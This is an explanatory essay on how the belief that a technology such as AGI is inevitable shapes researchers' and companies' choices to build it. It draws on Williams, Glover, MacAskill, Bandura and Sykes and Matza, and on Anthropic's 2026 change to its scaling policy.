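# How belief that a technology is inevitable shapes researchers' choices to build it

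## What it means to call a technology inevitable

An inevitability claim is the claim that someone will build a technology regardless of what any one person or group decides. Scientists and engineers who work on dangerous technologies often defend their work this way. Physicists have made the claim about nuclear weapons, and virologists about experiments that make viruses spread more easily. AI researchers now make it about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as able as people across most mental work. Some who have studied the claim think it is a sound reason for doing the work, some think it is an excuse, and some think it is a self-fulfilling prediction.

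In 1998, two years after the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep, the Chicago physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a person. President Clinton had by then declared a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning. "Cloning is inevitable," Seed said. "If I don't do it, someone else will." Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, quotes the remark alongside one from the same year by Andy Grove of the chip maker Intel, who held that whatever can be done will be done, by newcomers if the established firms decline. Seed never cloned anyone, and nobody else has been shown to have cloned a person, although biologists in Shanghai removed much of the doubt about whether it was possible when they cloned macaque monkeys in 2018.

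### Four claims in one word

Seed's remark makes two different claims, one about cloning and one about Richard Seed. People who call a technology inevitable may mean any of four things:

1. The technology is possible.
2. Someone will build it.
3. Someone would build it about as soon without me.
4. No group could agree to stop it.

A technology can be possible without anyone ever building it, and even if someone is sure to build it, the date may still depend on who works on it. Human cloning is very probably possible, but nobody is known to have done it. Suppose that some weapon is certain to exist by 2050, and that one unusually good team would bring it forward from 2045 to 2040. The forecast is right whether or not the team takes part, but its work removes five years that may have been long enough to write a treaty or find a defence. Philosophers call this the team's counterfactual effect,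 meaning the difference between what happens if the team acts and what would have happened otherwise.

Whether a technology would be built "without me" also depends on who is speaking. A junior engineer in a field of thousands can say with some confidence that the work would go on without her. The head of a leading laboratory can say so with less confidence, and a government that funds half the field can hardly say it at all. A thousand researchers may each be right that their own departure would delay a project by less than a day, but if they all left together, they could delay it by more than a thousand days or even end it. So a person can be replaceable and still belong to a group that could stop the work. Conversely, a single laboratory might be able to stop the work if only it knows how to do the difficult step, even when nobody can get rival states to agree to anything.

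Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, shows how someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post in which he explained his decision. He has no doubt that superhuman AI is possible, expects it soon, and does not think the world is on track to prevent a global race for it. Yet he calls himself "optimistic about the potential for coordination" and thinks that recent incidents have made agreements between American companies on the pace of development more workable. These views are consistent, because a person can predict that nobody *will* stop something while believing that they *could*.

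Coxon is less definite about whether he is replaceable. He asks other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", but he never says that his leaving will delay anything. Someone in his position could consistently believe that leaving would delay the technology and still expect someone to build it eventually. He might think, for example, that his old team was months ahead of its rivals and that few people could do his job.

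Of the four claims, only the one about replacement bears directly on a personal choice. A researcher deciding whether to take a job needs to know what would be different if she said no. She cannot learn this from the fact that a technology is possible, or from a forecast that it will arrive at some point. The replacement argument ("if I do not do it, someone else will, so my doing it changes little") depends entirely on the claim that the technology would arrive as soon without her. The participation argument (since it will come anyway, better that careful people build it) also relies on that claim.

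Whether a group could agree to stop matters mostly to people who might organise or join such a group. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the United States Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal took AI to be inevitable and concluded that attempts to pause it were unfeasible. Whether or not he was right, the feasibility of a pause was relevant to deciding what a legislature should try. It matters less directly to a researcher. If agreement is possible, she can press for it, as well as choosing whether to join the work or refuse. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs did something similar in July 2026, when they signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.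 A signatory who keeps working at a lab may think that everyone could slow down together but that she would change nothing by stopping alone.

### Technological determinism

The broadest ground for calling a technology inevitable is technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism* divides this view into the claim that technology develops along a predictable path that culture and politics cannot alter, and the claim that it then organises society in ways that further its own development. The first claim is the one that matters to a researcher deciding whether to take a job, because if it is true, no refusal or treaty makes any difference to a technology on that path. Most researchers don't need so broad a belief, though, because anyone in a crowded, well-funded field can think herself replaceable without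 holding any theory of history.

Historians and sociologists of technology have mostly rejected determinism. They usually object that people's wants, money and institutions determine which technologies get developed. *Technological determinism* (EBSCO) gives the example of medicine, where companies develop new drugs because people want treatments for conditions they already have. The sociologist Wiebe Bijker made a related point about the bicycle. Athletic young men of the 1870s liked the high-wheeled machine because it was fast and frightening, while other riders wanted one they would not fall off. This disagreement, as well as engineering, shaped the design that prevailed. Other scholars study the belief in inevitability itself. Dotson (2015), for example, examines the social processes that lead citizens to think a technology is obligatory or unavoidable.

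The objection is a good one, but it weakens the replacement claim less than its supporters sometimes suppose. If demand for a drug drives its development, another chemist will usually take over when one resigns. The objection does weaken the claim that no group could stop the work, because governments and funders help to create the demand and can withdraw it. Even so, where firms or states that decline a technology lose ground to those that adopt it, each may have a real choice at the time, yet their choices may make no difference to the outcome over fifty years. Determinism is more plausible over longer periods and under fiercer competition, but a researcher's decision concerns the next two or three years.

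*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces determinism about AI from Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction, to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who argued in 1983 that a runaway acceleration of technology was inevitable. Ten years later Vinge set out three mechanisms: technical progress keeps accelerating, machines smarter than people set off an "intelligence explosion", and the prize is so large that people will do anything to get there first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then argued that although each technology levels off, its successor improves faster, so progress across the whole series stays exponential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful, making the outcome conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed.

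Fisher and Severini call the Vinge and Kurzweil position "strong" and Bostrom's "weak". The difference between "certain" and "likely" matters to anyone making a decision, because if AGI is only likely, someone's choices could change the odds. Vinge's third mechanism differs from the other two because it concerns how people behave when they see a large prize. Historians and psychologists can check it against what people have done, but nobody can check a curve projected into the future that way.

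Several critics think that talk of inevitability in AI is mainly rhetoric that serves the companies. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a narrative in which superintelligence is bound to come and only its makers can keep people safe from it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and finds that they present AGI as the next item in a long historical series, when it could as easily be presented as the result of recent investment decisions. This reading is persuasive for Altman, who arranges human history into named Ages, but less so for Amodei, at least in the passage quoted. He says there that certain moral intuitions lead eventually to democracy and the rule of law and that AI could get people there sooner, which makes democracy sound inevitable but leaves open whether anyone has to build AGI.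 A self-serving statement can also be true, so a study of rhetoric cannot settle whether the technology would arrive without the people who use that rhetoric.

The charge of determinism can also be applied too broadly to be useful. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds some form of determinism in three parties that agree about very little: the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects markets and technology to bring prosperity; the DAIR institute, which challenges deterministic stories about AI; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. The paper calls MIRI's account explicitly fatalistic, while granting that MIRI sees a narrow window for intervention. But MIRI's own *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists among its main points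 that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert the catastrophe. MIRI's writers are confident that superintelligence is possible and alarmed at how near it seems, but they believe it can be stopped and are asking governments to act, so "fatalistic" is the wrong word for them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A survey records what people believed, or were willing to say they believed, when they answered it. It can show how common a belief is, but not whether people held it before choosing their career. Answers also depend heavily on wording. Nolan reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer to a question specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI was 10 per cent. Disaster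 from loss of control cannot be likelier than disaster from any cause, so some of the difference must come from the phrasing or from who answered which question. Answers to a question about whether AGI is "inevitable" would be even harder to interpret, since a respondent could say yes and mean any of the four claims. The same caution applies to the University College London survey of AI researchers.

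Interviews and memoirs give reasons in people's own words, which surveys seldom do, but people may have come up with those reasons after they chose. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Even if he is right about both, his account doesn't show how much building would continue if either one disappeared. Coxon himself told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it can help to justify pushing ahead. He was describing colleagues he had just left, and people who leave have their own choices to justify. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is decent evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about other people's motives. Memoirs have the further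 weakness that their writers usually know how events turned out.

Experiments can test whether people are more willing to do a harmful thing when they believe it will happen anyway. An experimenter randomly assigns participants to two groups, tells one group that someone else will do the harmful thing if they refuse, and tells the other that refusing will prevent it. Because the assignment is random, the difference in the groups' behaviour comes from what they were told. But the setting is artificial. The sums of money are usually small, the session is short, and participants know whether someone else will act if they refuse. A physicist or an AI researcher has to guess, and their salary and friendships often depend on the answer.

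Historical cases involve real stakes, but they are few and not a random sample. Projects that produced a weapon leave archives and biographies, while a line of research that a few people quietly decided against may leave nothing, so the record probably makes technologies look more inevitable than they were. Writers also choose cases that suit their argument. Human cloning suits an essay against inevitability, and someone arguing the other side would pick a different technology. Each case also happened only once, so nobody can find out what would have happened in 1998 if Richard Seed had had more money for human cloning.

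### What people disagree about

One dispute is whether the inevitability claim is true, and in particular whether the technology would have arrived as soon without the person making the claim. The answer can vary by technology and by person. The best evidence comes from historical cases of rival teams and near-simultaneous discoveries, and from what happened to projects after important people left or refused to join.

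People also disagree about whether the belief drives choices or follows them. A researcher may join a project because she thinks it will go ahead anyway, or she may join because she wants the work and later take comfort in thinking it would have gone ahead without her. The two look much the same in an interview, so telling them apart takes experiments or records of what people believed before they chose.

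The remaining dispute is whether anything can change the belief, and whether people would act differently if it changed. This dispute also bears on whether the belief is true. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in a transformative AGI creates pressure to reach it first. If they are right, how soon the technology comes depends partly on how many people think it is coming, so a researcher who changes her mind about that also changes the odds very slightly.

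## The argument for building what will be built anyway

The replacement argument and the participation argument sound alike, but they rest on different premises and reach different conclusions.

The replacement argument goes:

1. If I decline the work, someone else will do it.
2. That person will do it about as well and about as soon as I would.
3. So the technology will arrive at about the same time, and do about as much harm, whether or not I take part.
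4. My taking part has no other bad effects large enough to matter.
5. An act is wrong only if it leaves the world worse than it would otherwise have been.
6. So it is not wrong for me to take part.

The conclusion is only that taking the job is permissible. A researcher still needs a reason to take it, such as the salary or the interest of the problem.

The participation argument is more ambitious, because it concludes that the careful researcher should take the job:

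1. The technology will arrive about as soon whether or not I take part.
2. How much harm it does depends partly on how carefully people build it.
3. If I take part, they will build it more carefully than if my replacement does.
4. This gain outweighs any harm I do by taking part, including any speeding up.
5. I ought to do whatever leads to the best outcome.
6. So I ought to take part.

The replacement argument is strongest if the person who would step in is just like the researcher, but the participation argument requires that person to be about as fast and less careful. A researcher who uses both is saying that a laboratory could easily find someone as skilled as she is, but not as careful. That can be true, but "someone else will do it" is no evidence that the particular person who replaced her would be less careful.

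The participation argument can hold even if its first premise is false, provided the researcher would make the technology so much safer that it was worth having a month earlier. The smaller the gain in safety, the more the argument depends on the technology coming anyway.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case is in the philosopher Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. When George says he opposes chemical warfare, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and would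 push the research harder.

George therefore faces both arguments, and he has a family to feed. Under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare, he should obviously take the job. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. He thought utilitarianism left out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does, rather than for what other people do. He objected to the fifth premise of each argument and did not want to rely on disputing the facts. A utilitarian might argue that George should refuse because of the effect on his peace of mind, or on others who hear of his choice. Williams thought neither effect would change the answer, since George's distress is only one man's and hardly anybody would hear of his choice.

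Jonathan Glover took almost the opposite position in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He began with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons, agrees that his country would do better not to develop them, and says truthfully that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover noted that this argument, if good, also seems to defend working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs. Yet he thought it very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their results, as he largely did himself. He accepted something close to the fifth premise and disputed the fourth.

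Glover pointed out that the argument "someone else will do it" applies only to the work itself, and that deciding whether to take a job has other consequences. The scientist could have spent those years on something useful, while the rival candidate may not care about being useful and probably would not have. If he refuses on principle, he makes weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can without losing it, he has to lie for years, and Glover doubted that people can confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

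Glover admitted that, despite these effects, the balance may favour taking the job if the scientist has a large family, few prospects and no influence over anyone. George is roughly in that position, so the two philosophers agree about what he should do if only consequences count. But few people who now invoke the argument are like him. A well-known researcher has other offers and an audience, so Glover's side effects could easily outweigh a small difference in the speed of the work.

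George also knows what will happen if he refuses, because Williams stipulated it. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams calls this a "reliable choice", meaning that it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to the worse outcome. He adds that the more horrible the act, the more certain the outcome has to be. He had no patience with people who pretend that no choice is ever reliable. But a researcher who is told that a rival will build the technology anyway has only a forecast, often from someone who wants to hire her.

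### Replaceability as career advice

William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, extended the replacement argument to people choosing careers in order to do good. He wrote mainly about "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary, and discussed weapons work only in passing. He agreed with Williams about George, but thought many controversial jobs were unlike George's. His paper carefully explains how replacement changes the value of a job.

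MacAskill imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire the next candidate, who might save nine. Sophie's counterfactual effect is therefore one life a week. The same subtraction applies to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, somebody would have done the job anyway, so she is responsible for extra carbon emissions only if she causes more than that person would have. She might cause fewer, because she cares about the climate. If she also gives away much of her salary, some people are better off and nobody is worse off.

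MacAskill does not extend this argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, because he thinks the moral reasons against them are much stronger and a decent person could hardly do them anyway. He counts the arms industry as merely controversial. For controversial jobs, he requires either that the worker leaves none of the supposed victims worse off or that the harm is a side effect she foresees but does not intend. A researcher building AGI could plausibly meet the second condition, since she does not want the disaster she fears. A chemist whose product is meant to poison people would find it harder to meet, though he may hope that nobody ever uses it.

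MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation has to explain why people admire Schindler. The example is a good argument against that rule, but it does less to justify joining a leading laboratory, because Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A researcher who joins to have influence usually has to be good at the job, and a laboratory that wants to influence its rivals has to keep up with them.

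### A worked example

An example with invented figures can illustrate how little one researcher's departure delays a technology. Suppose 2,000 researchers are working towards it, progress is proportional to their number, and all of them together would need 260 weeks, or five years. When someone leaves, replacement makes up for 80 per cent of the loss. The whole job takes 520,000 researcher-weeks (2,000 × 260), so dividing that by the effective number of researchers gives the new length in weeks.

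| Who leaves | Length of the path | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, 80% made good | 260.026 weeks | 0.026 weeks (about 4 hours) |
| One researcher, no replacement | 260.13 weeks | 0.13 weeks (about 22 hours) |
| 1,000 together, 80% made good | 289 weeks | 29 weeks |
| 1,000 together, no replacements | 520 weeks | 260 weeks |

A thousand separate delays of 0.026 weeks add up to 26 weeks. If a thousand people left together and nobody replaced them, they would delay the technology by 260 weeks, ten times as long. Most of the difference arises because nobody replaces them, which multiplies the delay by five. The rest arises because each departure slows the project more when fewer people remain, which doubles the delay again. So even if a researcher is right that she would change the date by only four hours, it doesn't follow that researchers as a body could change it by only a few months.

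A delay of four hours in five years can matter if the stakes are high enough. If a weapon would kill 20,000 people a year, delaying it by four hours would spare about ten people. Glover warned against letting the scale of a problem make such a benefit seem negligible, since saving one life matters as much when a million others are in danger as when none are.

Glover also argued that a harm counts even when it is spread too thinly for anyone to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager can detect the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total.

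Some outcomes are all or nothing. Suppose a treaty would ban the weapon if governments finished it before the weapon arrived, and they are equally likely to finish it at any moment in a ten-year period around that arrival. Delaying the weapon by four hours then has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of allowing the treaty to be finished first. Kagan (2011) describes a harder kind of case, in which enough people acting together produce a bad result, but no single act seems to make a difference, whatever the others do. A researcher who does not know where the threshold lies usually faces an easier case, because her choice has a small chance of making a very large difference.

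The same arithmetic can test the participation argument. Suppose each extra week of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. By joining, a researcher brings the date forward by 0.026 weeks and raises that chance by about 2.6 in a million. She does good overall only if being more careful than her replacement lowers the chance by more than that. If nobody could have replaced her, she would have to lower it by more than 13 in a million. The most talented recruits therefore need the most influence over safety to justify joining, although they may also be the most likely to get it.

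### Anthropic's case for taking part

Companies as well as individuals make the participation argument, and Anthropic has made it in some detail. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that pledge.

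The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cites a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

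Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for future models. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest standard of security against theft by states was "currently not possible".

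These descriptions of the difficulty are fair, but they don't by themselves justify dropping the pledge, which was written for the case in which Anthropic could not build adequate safeguards. If that case was becoming likely, the company had reason to expect a pause. To drop the pledge, it needed a further reason to think that pausing would do more harm than continuing, and only the argument about rivals provides one.

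That argument holds only if rivals would carry on at about the same speed, they would be less careful, Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer, and Anthropic does not push the others to go much faster. The policy's explanation of the change does not discuss the last of these assumptions. Anthropic has some evidence that it influences its rivals, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. But if a company's promises encourage its rivals to make promises, dropping its own may encourage them to drop theirs, and that harm should be counted too.

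In an appendix to the February policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is that Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic cannot yet do as well. These conditions follow closely from the reasoning, since a company cannot argue that somebody else would do the same thing next month if it has a clear lead, or that careless developers would take over if all its rivals are careful. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and the promise to delay lapses once it no longer thinks so.

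Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the industry employees who called for a coordinated slowdown in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). This is consistent with refusing to stop alone. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks that August, then resumed under tighter controls. So a leading company can stop by itself for a short time, though a two-week pause doesn't show what would happen if it stopped for a year.

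### Imperfect replacements

Employers usually hire the person they expect to do the job better than the next candidate, and the effect of one person leaving depends heavily on the gap between the two. In MacAskill's charity example the replacement does 90 per cent as much good, but when he estimates the overall benefits of earning to give he assumes, to be conservative, that only half would have happened anyway. Using 50 per cent in the worked example raises the time lost to one departure from four hours to 11. Historical evidence is needed to judge how readily real projects replace people.

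The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill helped to found, once promoted the replaceability argument but later retreated from it. Its 2015 article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* says that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. It adds that, without a much more detailed analysis than the argument usually gets, nobody should be confident that they would have little impact. It also suggests asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

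Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and her successor because the successor leaves another post, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. If a weapons laboratory replaces George with a chemist who would otherwise have developed vaccines, his refusal results in less vaccine research. If it hires someone from another weapons laboratory, his refusal may slow that laboratory's work instead.

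A defender can accept all of this and reply that an imperfect replacement may be a reason to join. George's successor would have been worse in the way that mattered, because he was keener on the work. But this reply supports only the participation argument. The replacement argument depends on a researcher's work making no difference, which is less plausible the better she is at building the dangerous technology.

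### Complicity

Many people think it wrong to join a harmful project even if it would go ahead unchanged without them. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz defended this view in *Complicity* (2000). He argued that a person who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for it, regardless of how much difference her own part makes. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircrew took part that no one man's absence would have saved the city, but on Kutz's account each of them was still accountable for the bombing. Kutz's view contradicts the fifth premise of the replacement argument.

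Katz, who writes about whether shoppers share the blame for what sellers do, doubts that buying something counts as joining a group's action. He argues that a purchase can help cause a harm that would have happened without it, much as a tenth man pushing a car helps to move it even if nine would have been enough. On either account, complicity is easier to establish for a researcher than for a shopper, because she signs a contract, works towards a shared goal and often puts her name on the result. But Katz also recognises that showing someone is complicit does not explain why she should avoid complicity when her contribution is tiny.

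Glover replied more harshly that a person who says "let the evil come, but not through me" may be keeping his hands clean while other people suffer for it. He called this a possessive attitude to one's own virtue. He also thought the position depended on the doubtful idea that doing harm is worse than knowingly letting it happen. Williams answered that the charge fits only some refusals. A man is self-indulgent if he turns down the job because he cares about his image as a man of principle, but not if he turns it down because he opposes chemical weapons, since his concern is then with the weapons.

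Williams is more convincing about motives in this exchange, but a sincere refusal can still lead to deaths. He accepted this in the companion to George's case, where a captain offers to free nineteen of twenty captives if a visitor named Jim shoots one of them, and will otherwise have all twenty shot. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. Complicity can therefore matter and still be outweighed, and in the participation argument the prospect of preventing a disaster might outweigh it. Under the replacement argument, taking part brings the world no benefit, so even a modest objection to taking part may be enough to defeat the argument.

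### When every rival says the same

If Anthropic is justified in continuing because its rivals will, the same reasoning justifies each rival. Every company can also describe itself as the careful one, perhaps sincerely, but they cannot all be more careful than one another, so some of those relying on the participation argument must be wrong about its third premise. Outsiders can partly check how careful each company is by comparing what the companies do.

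The traditional response to such reasoning is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but Glover did not think this helped. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that the question has to describe the act fully. "What if every scientist worked on chemical weapons?" leaves out the fact that someone equally qualified would take this scientist's place. Once the question includes that fact, the answer is the same as when asking about one person's choice. Leaving out how others would behave can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear standoff might conclude that it ought to disarm, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that did.

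Glover's reply guards the individual against a bad inference, but it treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, which it isn't in a small industry. Companies watch one another, and each may be continuing mainly because it expects the others to. Glover recognised that individuals also influence one another through what he called spirals, in which one person's act changes how many others do the same, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. If a researcher's departure led nine colleagues to leave too, the delay in the worked example would grow from four hours to nearly two days. Glover thought that acts of moral independence could "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", though no one can predict when a spiral will start.

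He also conceded that the consequentialist view might do harm if it became popular, because most people would apply it carelessly and in their own favour. He answered that a morality can consistently require its followers to keep some of it to themselves. A company in a race, however, has a reason to make its views public. By publishing its policy, Anthropic has told its competitors that it will not promise to stop alone, but also what they could do to make it stop.

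## The view that inevitability is an excuse

The replacement argument shows at most that taking part is permissible, so anyone who relies on it must also have another reason for wanting the work. Sceptics think this other reason explains the whole choice. In their view, a researcher joins out of curiosity, or for pay, status or the company of people she admires, and brings up inevitability when someone asks how she can justify it. Experimental economists call this use of the argument the replacement excuse.

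Elon Musk warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later started an AI company. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, quotes his unusually frank explanation from June 2025. (The piece is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their 2025 book.) Musk said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He could then be a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant". His belief that AI was coming removed an objection to joining, but a spectator could have believed the same thing, and by his own account he joined because he wanted to be involved.

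Curiosity seems to have mattered more to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) reports that Bostrom once asked Hinton why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" work, which Hinton used to quote whenever people asked him this, according to Alpañés (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. He most wanted to discover how the brain works, and told CBS News that he had dreamt of winning a Nobel for that.

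Yudkowsky and Soares mention six- and seven-figure salaries, the respect of important people and the chance to be on the winning team. These motives would often be enough on their own to make an engineer take the job, and a laboratory with no rivals could offer most of them. If she would have taken the job anyway, her belief that rivals would build the technology doesn't explain why she took it. She can also cite that belief with little risk of being proved wrong, because nobody can check what would have happened without her.

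### Moral disengagement and neutralization

The psychologist Albert Bandura spent decades studying how people with ordinary moral standards come to do harm. He thought that people mostly keep to their standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. He used the term "moral disengagement" for the psychological means by which people do what they think is wrong without blaming themselves. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) describes eight of these, including euphemism, dehumanising the victims and ignoring the results.

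Two of Albert Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement concern responsibility. People displace responsibility when they treat someone else, usually an authority, as responsible for their actions. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter told participants that he took full responsibility and ordered them to keep increasing the punishment they were giving another person. People diffuse responsibility when they spread it so widely that nobody feels much of it, for example by dividing up a task or deciding as a group. Bandura quotes a prison guard who strapped the prisoner's legs to the chair at 126 executions and said, "I never pulled the trigger. I wasn't the executioner."

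Bandura also separates a sense of duty to one's superiors from a sense of accountability for what the work does. The most useful functionaries have a strong sense of duty but feel no accountability for the effects of their work. An engineer could be like this without being lazy or callous. She might stay until midnight to fix a training run and still think that responsibility for what the finished model does to the world lies with the company, or with "the race".

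"Someone else would have done it" resembles several items on Bandura's list, though it is not on the list itself. A speaker who blames the race displaces responsibility onto it, as a soldier might by blaming his orders, and Bandura notes that people excuse themselves by seeing their conduct as forced by "compelling circumstances". The participation argument resembles what he calls exonerating comparison, in which people first judge the peaceful alternatives to be ineffective, then conclude that their own harmful act will prevent more suffering than it causes. Bandura distrusts such calculations because the future is uncertain and people can make a threat seem as grave as they need it to be. Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge to pause has this structure, but so does any correct argument for the lesser evil, so the structure alone can't show that anyone is making excuses.

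Bandura's evidence comes mostly from atrocities, experiments on punishment, and studies of aggressive children. It shows that decent people can disengage morally, but not how often scientists do.

Sociologists had reached a similar idea decades earlier by studying young offenders. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) noted that many delinquents felt ashamed when caught, admired honest people and had firm views about whom one shouldn't rob. Delinquents seemed to believe in the rules they broke, so Sykes and Matza doubted the common theory of the time that they lived by a moral code in which crime was admirable. They proposed that delinquents used five kinds of justification for breaking the rules. The third column below is an attempt to translate each one for a laboratory.

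| Technique | A young offender's version | A researcher's version |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I didn't mean it" | The race leaves us no choice |
| Denial of injury | "I didn't really hurt anybody" | It would have come just as soon without me |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming to them" | The enemy would use it on us |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Everybody's picking on me" | Our critics don't understand the work |
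| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I didn't do it for myself" | My team and my country need this |

Bandura's list overlaps with this one enough that Ljubicic (2018), in *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt*, complains about how little credit the two sociologists get. The first two rows both include appeals to inevitability, but of different kinds. Someone who says "The race leaves us no choice" denies having chosen at all. Someone who says "It would have come just as soon without me" admits the choice but denies that it did any harm, a claim that an outsider can at least investigate.

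If Sykes and Matza are right, only people who accept a rule need an excuse for breaking it. A researcher who expects AGI to be wonderful doesn't need an excuse for building it. The excuse theory therefore applies best to people who say the technology may be catastrophic and build it anyway.

Sykes and Matza also thought that a justification could come before the act and make it possible, and Bandura agreed that people seldom do harm until they have justified it to themselves. An excuse may only comfort someone who would have acted anyway, or it may remove the moral doubt that would have stopped them. If it removes the doubt, taking the excuse away should change what people do, and economists have tested this in the laboratory.

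### Why engineers build what they fear

Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as hostile to AI companies as anyone, explain engineers' choices more by ordinary human failings than by cynicism. They see some truth in the cynical explanation, since a few people at the companies say openly that the world will probably end whoever builds AI, so they may as well get rich first. But they think this explanation is "somewhat overdoing things".

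One failing is that people get used to risk. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers to anaesthetists, who for more than two decades accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's. The anaesthetists had studied the problem at length, but their rate compared well with death rates elsewhere in medicine. Another failing is over-optimism about a favourite solution. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many who talk about extinction don't feel it as something that could happen to their own friends. The people who felt that possibility most strongly in 2015 didn't found AI companies, so those who did had disproportionately found some way to reassure themselves.

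This account doesn't fit well with moral disengagement, because an engineer who doesn't feel the danger has little guilt to relieve and so little need for an excuse. The two accounts could apply to different people, or to the same person before and after a frightening result.

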